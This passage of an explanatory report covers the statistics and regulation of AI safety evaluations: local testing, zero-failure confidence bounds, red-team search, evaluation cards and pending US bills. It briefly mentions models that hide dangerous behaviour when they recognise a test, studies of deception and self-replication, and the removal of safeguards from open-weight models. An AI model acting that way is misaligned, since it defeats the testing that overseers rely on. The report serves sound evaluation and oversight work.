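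The other organisations on the list can still qualify through a small local test. The tester could run the system on 500 of an organisation's own invoices and allow at most eight failures. An organisation with a true failure rate of 3% would pass less than 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 93% of the time.

### Releasing in stages and testing again

Releasing the agent in stages limits the damage from anything the test missed. The agent goes first to the seven organisations that passed, then to others as they complete local tests. Staff at each organisation record every payment they reverse. If the reversal rate is well above the local test result, the next stage should not go ahead.

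AI developers already release some models this way, although they choose the first users for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and later added another 150 organisations. Such partners can report problems and defend themselves better than most users can, so a good record among them is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a small clinic or a school.

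The plan should also list the changes that require a new test. A new model version affects every setting, so the tester should repeat the whole evaluation, ideally running both versions on the same invoices so that differences between invoices cancel out. A new tool, such as one that lets the model approve refunds, needs testing wherever staff will turn it on. The tester should treat new kinds of users as a new setting. Each test should check the spread of failure rates across organisations as well as the average, because an update could lower the rate in seven organisations and raise it in the eighth.

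Once the developer has studied and corrected the system's failures at the shipping company, that company is no longer a held-out setting. It belongs with the four settings used for adjustment, and the next evaluation needs a new random draw of held-out settings.

### What a test with no failures can show

Evaluations of dangerous behaviour often find no failures at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

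(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 299 trials without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate under those conditions is below 1%. For any other failure rate p, the number of trials needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The table compares these numbers with two existing tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

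| True failure rate | Clean trials needed | Chance that 520 trials find nothing | Chance that 2,100 trials find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% | 81% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 98% |

Kaur uses the first row to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to detect a 1% failure rate reliably, so a clean result on one of them is evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But the lower rows show that the same suites would usually miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

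A regulator may reasonably want more than 95% confidence. Suppose it considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a safe model fails in 0.5% of trials and an unsafe one in 1%, Kaur calculates that the regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to approve the model. With failure rates of 0.005% and 0.01%, it would need 92,097.

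#### Trials that are not independent

These numbers are too low if the trials resemble one another. Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

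In the accounting example, pooling hid how much this correction matters. Each organisation's 5,000 invoices form a group, and the correlation within each group is only about 0.008. But the groups are so large that the correction divides the sample size by about 39. The 40,000 invoices therefore provide roughly as much evidence about the average organisation as 1,000 independent ones.

Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That implies a rate per prompt of 0.3% to 3.1% (95% confidence interval). But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

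#### Trials from another setting

Running more trials in one setting also doesn't measure the failure rate in another. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of requests in English and 5% in Hindi. A test of 299 English requests would have no failures 74% of the time. Testing a million English requests would give a very precise estimate of the English failure rate but still no measurement of the Hindi rate.

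Kaur shows that, in general, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate for a different mix of requests, unless someone can justify a link between the two. Such a link looks doubtful for common safety tests. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble what real attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

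### Evidence about very rare harms

A system that handles a million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 would fail ten times a day. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the practical limit for a benchmark, which is too few to rule out that failure rate. The limit is debatable, since Anthropic's search for unauthorised access suggests that computing power may allow far more trials. Inventing hundreds of thousands of realistic situations that differ from one another is much harder than running more trials.

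A skilled search can provide stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of attackers can find the dangerous behaviour in 90% of models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of models that don't. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because a dangerous model has a 10% chance of producing a clean result, while an acceptable one has a 90% chance. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%.

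The second percentage, how often the team reports the behaviour in acceptable models, matters as much as the first. If it were 85%, five searches that found nothing would lower the odds less than one such search by the better team. Developers who publish only how often attacks succeed omit this percentage. A whole search counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers try, because they choose each prompt based on the result of the last.

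To estimate the 90%, the team has to try its search on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the results of such trials. The estimate may also be too high for a model that recognises that it is being tested and hides the behaviour.

For the rarest and worst harms, it may be better to make the failure impossible than to estimate its rate. An accounting agent without access to the payment system can't empty an account, and testing that restriction is simpler than testing the agent's judgment. But the restriction has to exist in every setting, and a customer removes it by connecting the agent to a bank.

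### Reporting the scope and limits of a result

A result from the insurer is useful to other insurers only if they can see where it came from. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public format that combines records of what a benchmark is meant to measure, how someone ran it, and which model they tested. Each score has a path with up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule, so a reader can tell whether two scores with the same label measure the same thing.

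Each card's four signals show whether another team could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Researchers can view the missing settings in detail. A summary view gives officials and other readers the same information in plain language, including what the benchmark measures, its main caveat, and its intended users or uses. A card for the accounting agent might fill in those three fields as follows.

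| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What it measures | Share of invoices on which version 3 makes a payment or entry that staff have to reverse |
| Main caveat | Rates ran from 0.3% to 3.3% in eight organisations. In a new one, expect 0.14% to 7.0% |
| Intended for | Approving use in the seven organisations that passed. Others need a local test of 500 invoices |

Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported scores on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. These cases are a small and perhaps unusual part of the record, but the differences are a reason not to rely on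 a single source.

The cards can't fix a weak evaluation. They show what is missing without grading it, and the 5% threshold doesn't depend on the number of test items. None of the five levels is the deployment setting, so an evaluator who has measured the spread between settings has to report it in the caveat. Kaur's reporting template would fill part of that gap with entries for the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the correction for similar prompts, and the strongest claim the design supports.

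*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* describes a "Validity Case", a document that ties each permitted use to the evidence for it. The document also states what happens if the evidence fails, such as a narrower use, more testing, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of decisions already made. A regulator could treat the decision rule for the accounting agent as the core of such a document.

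### Current rules and proposals

The strongest existing legal duties apply to particular uses. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires risk management, testing, and data suited to the context of use. Providers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure, and give information about the system to the organisations that deploy it. These duties fit an evaluation across settings well, but the Act sets no minimum number of settings or maximum spread between them.

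The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk. One part, MEASURE 2.5, concerns demonstrating before deployment that a system is valid and reliable. The accompanying playbook treats external validity separately and recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions it was tested in. An evaluator could follow all of this guidance with the accounting plan.

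Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law by early December 2026. The table compares them with the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that technology companies signed in September.

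| Measure | Who tests or audits | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
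| White House accord | External auditors hired by the companies | None, because the commitments are voluntary |

The new regulator would set up the evaluations, so whether they sampled several settings would depend largely on rules that nobody has written yet. The SAFE AI Act would cover models used only inside the company as well as those released to the public, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The first version of the FRONTIER Act already provided for testing over a longer period. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists ongoing assessments, incident reporting and independent audits among that bill's requirements.

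States have concentrated on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The accord has the nearest deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor would start work a month before the standards were due. The companies could make the audits more useful by asking the auditors to choose the test settings and publish how much the results vary between them.

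### Certification before release or approval by setting

Supporters of certification before release can point to irreversible harms. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider monitoring necessary but insufficient for the gravest cases, in which people might be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it. A hospital can check whether a model summarises its records correctly, but it has no means of checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and that harm would fall mostly on people outside the hospital.

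A certificate needs evidence that holds outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviours that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-replication, and rated none of them high on external validity. They say responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours under realistic conditions. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so newer studies may be better. Even so, a regulator that waited for strong evidence on these behaviours might wait indefinitely, while issuing a certificate without it could give false confidence.

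Approval by setting suits ordinary failures, which differ between settings and which staff can notice and correct. It also lets the insurer start using the accounting agent while the developer is still working on the shipping company's problems. The total work depends on how many organisations need a test. If grading takes ten minutes per invoice, a local test of 500 invoices takes about 83 hours to grade, and the central test of 40,000 takes about 6,700, as long as 80 local tests. Small organisations might be unable to spare even 83 hours, and would be tempted to rely on another organisation's result.

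Whether one central test is enough depends mainly on how much results vary between settings. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the range for a new organisation would be 0.5% to 2.1%, and the agent could be deployed at all 60 organisations without local tests. An evaluator has to sample several settings to measure this variation, so even a regulator that prefers central certification needs some evidence from each kind of setting.

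Delay has drawbacks under both approaches. PPC Land reports that a US order signed in 2026 on government review of advanced models before release allows 30 days, after industry objected to a draft that allowed 90. METR's published assessments of three successive versions of Claude Mythos 5 were 12 and 10 weeks apart. At that pace, a 90-day review of each version would still be running when the next was ready, and users would meanwhile keep an older version that might fail more often. A 30-day review would fit but would leave little time to test in many settings. Developers could shorten the wait by preparing the settings and grading rules before the model is finished.

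A regulator can combine the two approaches by dividing the harms between them. A central body would test the system before release for severe harms that any user could cause anywhere, and each hospital, bank or court would approve the system for its own work. For the accounting agent, the central body would test for payments to unknown accounts, and each organization using the agent would check for ordinary errors.

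Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the central test more important. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or correct it for everyone at once, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards, so testing before release should include versions with the safeguards removed. Local approval is easier in one respect for a hospital that runs such a model itself, because the model stays the same until the hospital replaces it. But someone who downloads a model to commit fraud won't apply for approval, and a developer in another country may publish the weights without submitting them to any regulator that requires a test.
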